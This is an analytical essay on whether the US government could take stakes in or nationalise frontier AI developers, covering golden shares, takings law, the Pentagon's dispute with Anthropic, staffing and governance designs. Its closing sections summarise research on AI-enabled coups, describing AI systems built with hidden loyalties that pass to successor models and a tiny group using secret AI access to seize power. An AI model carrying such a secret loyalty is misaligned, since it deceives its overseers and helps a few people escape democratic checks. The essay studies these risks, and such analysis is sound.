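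### Avi-Yonah's case for a golden share

Avi-Yonah thinks control is a better reason than revenue for the government to take shares in AI companies, which rarely pay dividends. He therefore sees the lack of a golden share as an important gap in Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal, which offers only limited governance rights. He points out that Britain and other countries have used golden shares to control privatised utilities.

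He also cites the government's plan, announced in May 2026, to take stakes totalling $2 billion in nine quantum-computing companies. Quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so he thinks the stakes are more about control than profit. He argues that AI is at least as dangerous, so the government should seek golden shares in the leading AI companies too.

Avi-Yonah's comparison with government stakes in quantum-computing companies has two weaknesses. An ordinary stake doesn't give the government a veto, and the government's motive for buying one doesn't show that the purchase will improve security. His older precedent is better. From the late nineteenth century, American reformers treated railways, power companies and other essential businesses as public utilities, subject to price controls and continuous supervision. But most of that control came from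 law rather than share ownership. Avi-Yonah suggests that AI may need a return to this approach.

A golden share could still be useful where Congress won't pass a law, because a company can agree to one by contract. But this flexibility is also dangerous, because a president could negotiate different vetoes with OpenAI and Anthropic and use them as he pleased. A licensing law applies to every developer and can require officials to give reasons.

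### Owner, customer and regulator at once

A government with shares in OpenAI might also buy its models for the armed forces and decide whether its next model is safe to release. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a Cato Institute article by Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), warns that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the shares' value, and that a procurement office might favour the company over its rivals. A president could also present political pressure as protecting the public's investment.

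The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much power a government already has as a customer. When the company refused to change its product, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk instead of choosing another supplier. It did this without owning any of Anthropic. Shares would add a financial motive to use that power to help one developer at another's expense.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts that small public stakes could help to share the gains from AI, but fears that companies would use them to buy political favour. Giving up a few percent of its shares may cost a company less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. He proposes safeguards for each of the government's roles:

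| Danger | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| The government goes easy on its own company | A separate fund holds the shares, not a ministry that regulates or buys AI, and its votes are capped or suspended |
| It buys the company's products to support the share price | Open tenders with records that auditors can check |
| It protects the company from rivals or lawsuits | No exemption from antitrust or product-liability law |
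| It tells the company what its models may say | No special power over models' output, and either no board seats or independent directors with a narrow financial task |
| It rescues the company if it fails | No automatic bailout and no guaranteed government contracts |

These rules are sensible for a fund that exists to share money, but they leave little reason to expect public shareholders to make AI safer. A fund without votes can't block a release, and a director with a narrow financial task would approve the release with a 2% risk of catastrophe. Kalash leaves safety to independent regulators and the courts, so under his plan the shares would provide the public only with money.

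The alternative is for the government to keep its votes and accept the conflict of interest, as it would under Senator Sanders's commission. If the commission approved a release and a separate regulator thought it too dangerous, the regulator would have to overrule another public body that had half of the company's votes and a fund that Congress wanted to spend. Separate offices, like those that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, would not remove the government's financial interest in AI. A regulator whose head the president could dismiss would find that interest especially hard to ignore.

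## Could a government take over a developer and keep it working?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property only for "public use" and with "just compensation". Public use would be easy to show. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes because its redevelopment plan served a public purpose, and preventing a catastrophe is a stronger purpose than redevelopment.

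Compensation is the harder condition to meet. The government must usually pay the property's market price at the time of the taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably owe OpenAI money even if it took only a copy of a model's weights. But owners can't use their right to compensation to block a lawful taking. The government can take the property first and leave them to sue for the price.

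### Who can order a seizure?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because American steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The majority held that a president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

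Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized OpenAI without a statute would be in much the same position as Truman.

Congress could pass such a statute. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and treats it as contingency planning. A few old laws also allow seizures in narrow circumstances. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, for example, the president can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Because that law addresses refusal to supply the military, it is less suited to taking over a laboratory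 whose next model might be dangerous.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. It now gives the president four main powers:

- **Priority.** The government can make a company accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. It can also allocate scarce materials and facilities.
- **Finance.** It can use loans and purchases to expand production.
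- **Information.** It can demand information from industry, as President Biden did from AI developers in 2023.
- **Cooperation.** It can give companies a defence against antitrust claims if they work together under its supervision for national defence.

None of these lets the government take over a company. The original Act did allow the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

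The priority power has limits too. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, or for something it doesn't supply. An AI developer could argue that its limits on military use are regular terms of sale, and that it has no model trained to ignore them. The government could dispute these claims or rewrite the regulations.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to imagine what would follow. The government wins access to a model without contractual limits, but the model still refuses some military requests because of its training. Officials then demand a version that is equally capable and doesn't refuse. They can't specify that product as they would a ventilator, because nobody fully understands how a model's training in values affects its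 abilities.

### Could Congress take half the shares?

Senator Sanders's bill would avoid paying compensation by calling the transfer of shares a tax. Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the label makes no difference. Shares are private property, and seizing half of a business is as much a taking as seizing half of a house. Control is central to ownership, and the plan openly aims at control. If the word "tax" were enough, Somin argues, the government could take over anyone's house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights.

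Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend taxes paid in goods. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds. They argue that a tax paid in company shares fits the same principle.

The oyster case shows that a tax need not be in cash, but it doesn't resolve Somin's point about control, because taking a tenth of the packers' empty shells gave Maryland no say in how they ran their businesses. Still, the Supreme Court has very rarely treated a federal tax as a taking. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), it left room to do so only if a tax was so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation. A high rate alone probably wouldn't be enough, since the federal estate tax takes 40% of the largest inheritances above an exemption. But a 50% levy that also gives the government half the votes is much closer to confiscation than a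 5% levy in non-voting shares.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states in proportion to their population. Brooks and Gamage accept in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax* that nobody knows how the Supreme Court would apply this rule to a tax on wealth. If it applied to the Sanders bill, the bill would be unworkable. West Virginia, with about 0.5% of the population, would have to supply about $36 billion of the $7 trillion fund, but it has hardly any AI companies to tax.

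Bearer-Friend and Polcz call their levy an excise, a kind of tax that Congress doesn't have to divide in this way. Supporters might also cite *Moore v. United States* (2024), which FindLaw summarises. An American couple owned shares in an Indian company that had earned income for years without paying it out. They challenged a tax bill of $14,729 on their part of that income, and lost. But the Court relied on the company having earned the income, while the Sanders levy would apply even to a developer that had never made a profit.

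A truly voluntary transfer would avoid many of these problems, but Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that a company can bargain freely with a government that controls its federal contracts, antitrust cases and data-centre permits. They add that the Trump administration has taken its existing stakes without clear authority from Congress. Somin also sees legal objections to deals made under government pressure, but considers such deals less obviously unconstitutional than the Sanders plan.

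### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details how far the government went against a company it didn't own. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

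In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

Officials also worried about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

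On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

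Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, the official whose memo justified the label emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

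Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them illegal on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic would.

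She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, which relied on *Youngstown*, because the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. *Youngstown* therefore protects a developer much better from seizure than from losing the government as a customer.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of managing military purchases during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the label by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but held that they were irrelevant under this law. Anthropic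 shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse to do something the Pentagon needed.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and banning it from defence work. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her warning matters for safety because every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

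On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, with the court yet to decide, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

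### What pressure could and couldn't achieve

While those cases were running, the government imposed its June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic abruptly took Fable offline. Trump put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in charge of the controls, according to Mueller. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to a possible way round Fable's safeguards. It says cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, with no settled rule about who could stop a release.

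| Power | What the government got | What it didn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | A stronger bargaining position | Unrestricted use of Claude |
| Supply-chain label | Anthropic's exclusion from defence work | A change in Anthropic's two restrictions |
| Export controls | Temporary limits on Fable and Mythos | Control over Anthropic's research or its next model |

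These powers could do serious damage. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures, if fully enforced, would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about working with it. But the government needed Anthropic too. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos by April, according to news reports in the court record.

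For people worried about catastrophic risk, the export controls matter most in the dispute because they suggest that a president can already halt a release without owning the developer. That power is unreliable, since nobody has established its limits and officials can use it for other purposes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz conclude instead that developers might prefer a public stake under a clear statute to unpredictable orders from the White House.

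### What would it cost?

Earlier in 2026, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $1.8 trillion or so, and Mueller reported in June that each could be worth around $1 trillion after going public. Buying both at the earlier valuations plus a 25% premium would cost the government about $2.3 trillion, which is roughly twice what the United States spends on defence in a year and equal to $6,700 for each American. Buying every company covered by the Sanders bill would cost about $14 trillion, nearly half of the country's yearly output.

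A government might be tempted to lower the price before taking over a developer. If a threat of seizure cut Anthropic's $965 billion value by a fifth, the company would be $193 billion cheaper. Courts usually ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, so the owners could demand the earlier price. That would be harder if the fall had a less direct cause, such as months of lost defence contracts.

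The government would also take on the company's obligations. According to jhallard, frontier developers have signed contracts to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, expecting investors to keep supplying money. A state owner would have to pay for that computing power or break the contracts, even if it had bought the developer to slow it down.

Google DeepMind would be harder to value because it is a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has no shares of its own. Experts would have to estimate its value as a separate company. Alphabet could also claim compensation for damage to the rest of its business, since Google's search engine and office software use DeepMind's models. If DeepMind were worth $500 billion by itself and losing it reduced the value of the rest of Alphabet by $200 billion (both invented figures), the government might owe $700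 billion.

If a government took only DeepMind from Alphabet, it would own a laboratory without the chips, data centres and products that Google provides. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* makes a similar objection to the Sanders bill, which would force such companies apart, arguing that research and products are often cheaper to coordinate within one company. The government could avoid the split by buying all of Alphabet, but it would then pay several trillion dollars and also own a search engine, YouTube and an advertising business. Alternatively, it could regulate Alphabet instead of nationalising it, leaving DeepMind where it is and requiring the company to obey orders about training and release.

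### People who can walk out

Most of a developer's value lies in its employees, who could resign after a government takeover. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many senior researchers are already rich enough to stop working, and a purchase at the market price would make leaving even easier by turning their shares into cash.

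jhallard argues that experienced researchers matter so much because developers have no reliable recipe for a better model. An experiment may succeed for reasons nobody understands, and a promising training run may fail and take weeks to diagnose. Researchers who have seen many such runs know things that aren't written down. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, with some pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but had still not caught up with the leading American developers when jhallard wrote in 2026. A government won't recreate a successful team by seizing a company's files if Meta couldn't do it by spending that much on hiring.

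The finished model would remain, but jhallard expects it to fall behind the best closed models within about three months. A government might accept that if it wanted to study dangerous systems or slow development, but could not if it wanted to lead the world in AI, especially with Chinese developers close behind.

jhallard's scenario has senior safety researchers leaving first, because the government has forced them to remove safeguards they believe in. Three or four departures then lead to reorganisations that slow down everyone else. It is a thought experiment about military pressure on a single company, and the order of departures depends on what the new owner wants. A state that ordered long pauses for safety might keep the safety researchers and lose the people who most want to build more capable systems. Those people could take what they know to a rival.

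There is some evidence that staff would object to coercion. In the Anthropic case, 38 people working in AI, including employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, signed a brief that criticised the government's measures. But signing a brief is much easier than resigning, and it is weak evidence of how they would react to a new owner that left their work alone.

Foreign employees could be the first to leave, even if they wanted to stay. jhallard reports that a meaningful share of frontier developers' staff hold visas or dual citizenship. Federal rules keep most non-citizens out of the civil service, and security clearances are normally only for citizens. If a state-owned laboratory required clearances for its most important research, it would exclude some of the people who knew that research best.

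### Paying the staff and renting the computers

The standard federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, less than many junior researchers earn at frontier developers. jhallard guesses that a top researcher may be paid 50 times as much as a good one. But a state-owned developer wouldn't have to use that scale. The Tennessee Valley Authority sets its own pay, and its chief executive has earned around $10 million a year in recent years. Contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, so most of its staff are not civil servants. However, federal rules limit how much a contractor can charge the government for one person's pay to well under $1 million, and Congress would have to lift that limit for AI researchers.

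Paying the 1,000 most important people $10 million a year each would cost the government $10 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the $2.3 trillion purchase price. The difficulty is political, since members of Congress would have to defend paying 1,000 public employees 25 times as much as the president.

Computing power is easier to keep than staff, who can resign. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government that bought either developer would depend on those suppliers. It could use the Defense Production Act to put the developer's orders ahead of other customers'. Other businesses would then get less computing power, and Amazon and Google would be supplying a state-owned competitor to their own models.

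All of these problems may shrink, because developers are trying to automate their own research. jhallard notes that a laboratory that depends on 15 executives and a lot of software would be much easier to take over than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government could wait for that to happen, but if the danger comes from the same automation, the takeover would become practical only when it was most urgent, and perhaps too late.

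### Rolls-Royce and Abadan

The British government nationalised Rolls-Royce in February 1971, after the cost of developing a new jet engine, the RB211, bankrupted the company. It took the aircraft-engine business and left the car business to be sold separately. Most of the engineers stayed, and Stanley Hooker, a celebrated designer, came out of retirement to lead the work on the RB211. The engine entered airline service in 1972 and became the basis of a successful family of engines. The government sold the company to private investors in 1987.

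Iran's nationalisation of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951 went very differently. The company's refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world and relied on British engineers and managers. Iran asked them to stay, but they refused to work for the new national oil company, and the last of them left in October. Iranian oil production fell by more than 95% between 1950 and 1952. Most of that fall was probably due to a British-led boycott, which left Iran with few buyers. Iranian workers also kept part of the refinery running, so the loss of staff did less damage than one might infer from the production figures.

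The employees' alternatives help explain why Rolls-Royce's engineers stayed and the British staff at Abadan left. Rolls-Royce's private owner had failed, and the government offered to save the engineers' jobs and the engine they had spent years designing. The Abadan staff had an employer that still wanted them and saw the takeover as theft. If OpenAI went bankrupt, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, a government rescue might keep its researchers as the Rolls-Royce rescue did. But if the government seized OpenAI because its models were dangerously capable, the company would probably be thriving, and its researchers would have offers from every rival the government had not also taken over.

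## Who would control a nationalised developer?

Different parts of the US government want different things from AI developers. While the Pentagon was trying to shut Anthropic out of defence work, its own National Security Agency was starting to use the company's Mythos model. If the government bought OpenAI, someone would have to decide which officials ran it. An admiral who wanted help breaking into Chinese networks would run it differently from the head of a science agency.

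### Five ways to run it

The United States already uses each of these designs for other work.

| Design | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Who sets the budget | Who could order a model trained, released or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of the defence department | The defence secretary, who answers to the president | Congress, in the yearly defence budget | The president or the defence secretary |
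| Civilian agency under the president, such as NASA | The president, who needs the Senate's consent to appoint but not to dismiss | Congress, each year | The head of the agency, on the president's instructions if he gives any |
| Multi-member commission, such as the former Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | The president appoints the members with the Senate's consent and can now dismiss most of them at will | Congress, each year | A majority of the members |
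| Government corporation, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | A board appoints the chief executive; the president appoints the board with the Senate's consent and can dismiss it | The corporation, from its own revenue | The chief executive or a majority of the board |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor, such as Los Alamos | The contractor, with the government's approval | Congress, through the department that holds the contract | The department, which sets the work; the contractor decides how to do it |

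A defence unit would give the president the shortest chain of command. Its owner would also be its main customer, so an officer who delayed a model for safety would be delaying a weapon that their superiors had asked for. Congress could refuse to fund it, but secrecy weakens that power. Congress funded the Manhattan Project although only a handful of its members knew what the money was for.

A president could give a civilian agency much the same orders as a military one. But the Senate would vote on whether to confirm the agency's head, and the armed forces would have to ask another department for the model they wanted. A dispute about whether the model was safe would then be more likely to reach the White House.

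A commission is harder for a president to pressure, but he can still overrule it if the law lets him. In late 1949 three of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered the commission to go ahead in January 1950. The law allowed the AEC to make bombs only with the president's consent and direction, obtained at least once a year. Congress could write a stricter rule for AI, requiring both the president and a majority of the commissioners to approve large training runs.

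The TVA is formally the most independent of the five. According to S&P Global, it funds its operations from about $12 billion in yearly revenue, so it doesn't need money from Congress. But in spring 2025 President Trump dismissed two of its directors within about a week. E&E News' *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum* reports that one was the chair, Joe Ritch, who lost his seat a day after the board chose the TVA's own chief operating officer as its next chief executive. Tennessee's two senators had wanted an outsider who would build nuclear plants faster.

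*Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions* (Camacho, 2025) describes Trump's dismissals of Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) directors as "perfectly legal". They left the board without a quorum, and so unable to take major decisions, for nearly a year. When the board met again in February 2026 with newly appointed members, it voted to keep open the TVA's two largest coal plants, which it had promised to retire. The Nashville radio station WPLN reports that directors thanked the Trump administration effusively.

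A board in that condition would be dangerous at an AI developer, because it could neither approve a new training run nor stop one it had already approved, leaving the chief executive to decide alone. Congress also has little financial leverage over a corporation with its own revenue, which makes the president's power to dismiss the board more important. This would matter less for a developer that still needed outside money for chips, because it would have to ask Congress or lenders for it.

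At Los Alamos, the contractor is a partnership of the research organisation Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University. The laboratory's director works for the contractor, so the president can't dismiss them directly, but he can dismiss the energy secretary, whose department can replace the contractor. The arrangement gives scientists some protection when they report bad news. The heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories each write a yearly assessment of the country's warheads, and the law requires the energy and defence secretaries to pass it to the president unchanged. But an AI contractor that refused to train a model would eventually lose the contract to one that agreed.

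A determined president could get his way under any of the five designs, but the designs differ in how many people he would have to replace first and how long that would take.

### When a president can dismiss an official

Removal protection is a legal rule that lets a president dismiss an official only for stated reasons. A protected official can keep the job after refusing to release a model that the president wants released. Congress has given this protection to the members of dozens of commissions. The Supreme Court accepted it in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

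The Court later narrowed that decision. During Trump's first term, it let him dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau had a single director instead of a board, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In March 2025 he fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of misconduct. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

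Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. The majority's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president.
2. Officials who use that power act for him, and he can't be responsible for people he can't dismiss.
3. The FTC uses executive power, because it writes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court.
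4. The president can therefore dismiss its members at will.

The majority argues that this improves accountability, since voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. It adds that agencies protected from the president often end up serving Congress instead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objects in her dissent that the ruling upsets a practice dating to 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions at will.

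The majority's argument works best for mistakes that a country can survive and correct. If a president dismisses a cautious commissioner and the next model merely embarrasses the government, voters can punish him. If the model causes a catastrophe, an election can't undo the harm.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is the main exception. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause. The case began when Trump tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court found that he had not given her due process. It didn't define what counts as sufficient cause, so he could try again, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future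 Fed firings*.

The Federal Reserve's exception, which supporters of an independent AI agency might hope to copy, rests on history that an AI developer doesn't have. The Court traces the Federal Reserve back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. The federal government owned a fifth of the shares in each bank, which is a precedent for a public stake in an AI company, but it would still be hard to persuade the Court that OpenAI belongs to the same tradition.

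Congress may have more power to protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court didn't decide whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The head of safety at a state-owned developer might be one. But the ruling also raises doubts about the job security of ordinary civil servants, so Congress could not be sure that the head of safety would be protected. A long fixed term, like that of the director of Naval Reactors, is an even weaker safeguard, because it doesn't by itself stop a president from dismissing the official early.

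### Would the Sanders commission be independent?

Senator Sanders published his bill 11 days before the *Slaughter* ruling. The text on the U.S. Senate website would let the president remove a commissioner "only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same wording that the Court refused to enforce for the FTC.

Lawyers could argue that the seven commissioners, whom the president would choose from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would have no executive power. The commissioners would hold shares and vote them, as any pension fund does, but would not write rules for the public, judge cases or sue anyone. The Supreme Court accepted that some offices Congress creates have no executive power, and left later cases to decide which ones.

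The argument would probably fail because the commission would have powers that no pension fund has. Its representatives on company boards could put public goals ahead of the other shareholders' interests, and nobody could sue them for it. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", and making OpenAI's directors pursue worker welfare looks very much like that. The bill also places the commission inside the Treasury.

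An early precedent supports the same conclusion. In 1790 Congress set up the Sinking Fund Commission to buy back government debt. It managed money and regulated nobody, and its members included the vice president and the chief justice. Slaughter cited it as an early example of independence. The majority replied that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could fire, and that he could also have removed the other two from the commission.

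If the Court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, the rest of the law would probably survive. In earlier cases the Court removed the unconstitutional protection and left the agency's powers intact, and a footnote in *Slaughter* defends that approach. The commission would then keep half the votes in every large AI company, and the president could dismiss all seven commissioners.

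If the commissioners voted four to three against releasing a model, the president could dismiss two of the four, and the remaining five would then approve the release by three votes to two. The bill sets no quorum, so he wouldn't have to wait for replacements. To fill the seats, he would have to choose from the lists and win the Senate's consent. Those requirements would slow a president who wanted a commission full of loyalists, but he could avoid them by leaving the seats empty.

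The president might influence more than the fund's half of the votes. The American Action Forum worries that other directors would change their positions for fear of government retaliation. The fund would also pay the commission's costs, so if the commission came under the president's control, Congress couldn't restrain it by cutting its yearly budget.

Congress could still make dismissals less useful to the president. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum requirements and supermajority votes among the options. If a release needed five votes out of seven, the president in the example couldn't get it by firing opponents, because he would still have only three votes. The bill allows at most four commissioners from any one party, so he would also need support from outside his party.

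The five-vote rule has to apply to approving a release, because if the commission needed five votes to block one, firing three members would ensure that it never blocked anything. Congress could also provide that the commission loses its votes if a court strikes down its members' protection from being fired. It would have to do this at the start, because a later Congress trying to take power back from the president would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

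### How AI could help a few people seize power

A president who can dismiss the commissioners still needs many other people to obey him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that would outperform top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. The models that existed when they wrote, in April 2025, were far less capable.

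Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. A third official then fired the prosecutor. If developers trained AI systems to obey one leader, and those systems replaced soldiers and officials, fewer people would have the chance to refuse.

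Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 people, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If AI systems replace 17 of them, the chance that the other three comply is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. In practice people watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions are not independent, but the number of people still matters.

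This can happen even if no leader is plotting anything. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that hurriedly buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when the two conflict.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the whole government while secretly working for one person. In 2025 developers could produce only crude versions that were easy to discover, and they would have needed engineers who might report the work. Both obstacles would shrink if AI systems took over AI research. A chief executive could tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors and eventually to systems the armed forces bought. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to try this.

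Their last mechanism is exclusive access, where a few people can use far better AI than everyone else. They use an estimate that the largest AI company could perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI became as efficient as the brain, that company could run between a million (10<sup>23</sup>/10<sup>17</sup>) and 10 billion (10<sup>23</sup>/10<sup>13</sup>) copies. Whoever controlled the copies would have an enormous staff of AI strategists and hackers, and hardly any people would be involved who could raise the alarm.

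This argument concerns what AI might make possible, and there is no record of such coups to test it against. Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but don't quantify it or say how many leaders would want to seize power. Coups have been rare in stable democracies, but they argue that this is partly because a coup there needs so many helpers.

### What a single state developer would change

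State ownership by itself makes it easier to train AI systems to obey one leader. The president already commands the armed forces, but he would have to persuade or force a private developer to train a model that obeys him, and it might refuse, as Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. If the government owned the developer, he could replace the managers who objected.

A merger into one project would affect the other two dangers more. Today a rival could use AI of similar quality to examine a suspicious model. If three rivals each had an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, at least one would find it about 88% of the time. After a merger, only the project would have the expertise to check, and the AI systems it used might share the hidden loyalty. The army would also depend on one supplier, so a single compromised model could affect every system the army used.

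A single project would have no competitors for customers, so it would have less reason to let outsiders use its best models. Forethought adds that if there were fewer projects, each would get more of the White House's attention, because there is only one president, and would develop closer ties to the White House as a result. The government could counter these effects with rules, such as one letting several companies sell access to the project's models. But such rules would be easier to reverse than competition, because the project could survive without them.

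If the government bought OpenAI and left Google and Anthropic in private hands, most of these checks would remain. Ending the race would require merging the developers, so the danger is greatest in proposals to nationalise for that purpose. Davidson and colleagues would centralise only if other risks made it necessary, and they prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation.

Their safeguards for a single project include formal rules on how officials may use the AI, oversight by several branches of government, and limits on what any one person can decide. They also suggest that the legislature might have to approve appointments to the top positions and removals from them. In the United States, the Senate can vote on appointments, but Congress almost certainly can't require the Senate's consent to remove the head of a national AI project. In *Myers v. United States* (1926),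 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required such consent before a president could remove a postmaster, and *Slaughter* reaffirms that decision.

### Executives and officials

Supporters of nationalisation can answer that a few people already have this kind of power and voters cannot remove them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased model and gradually use it to gain power for themselves. The government might not know the model exists.

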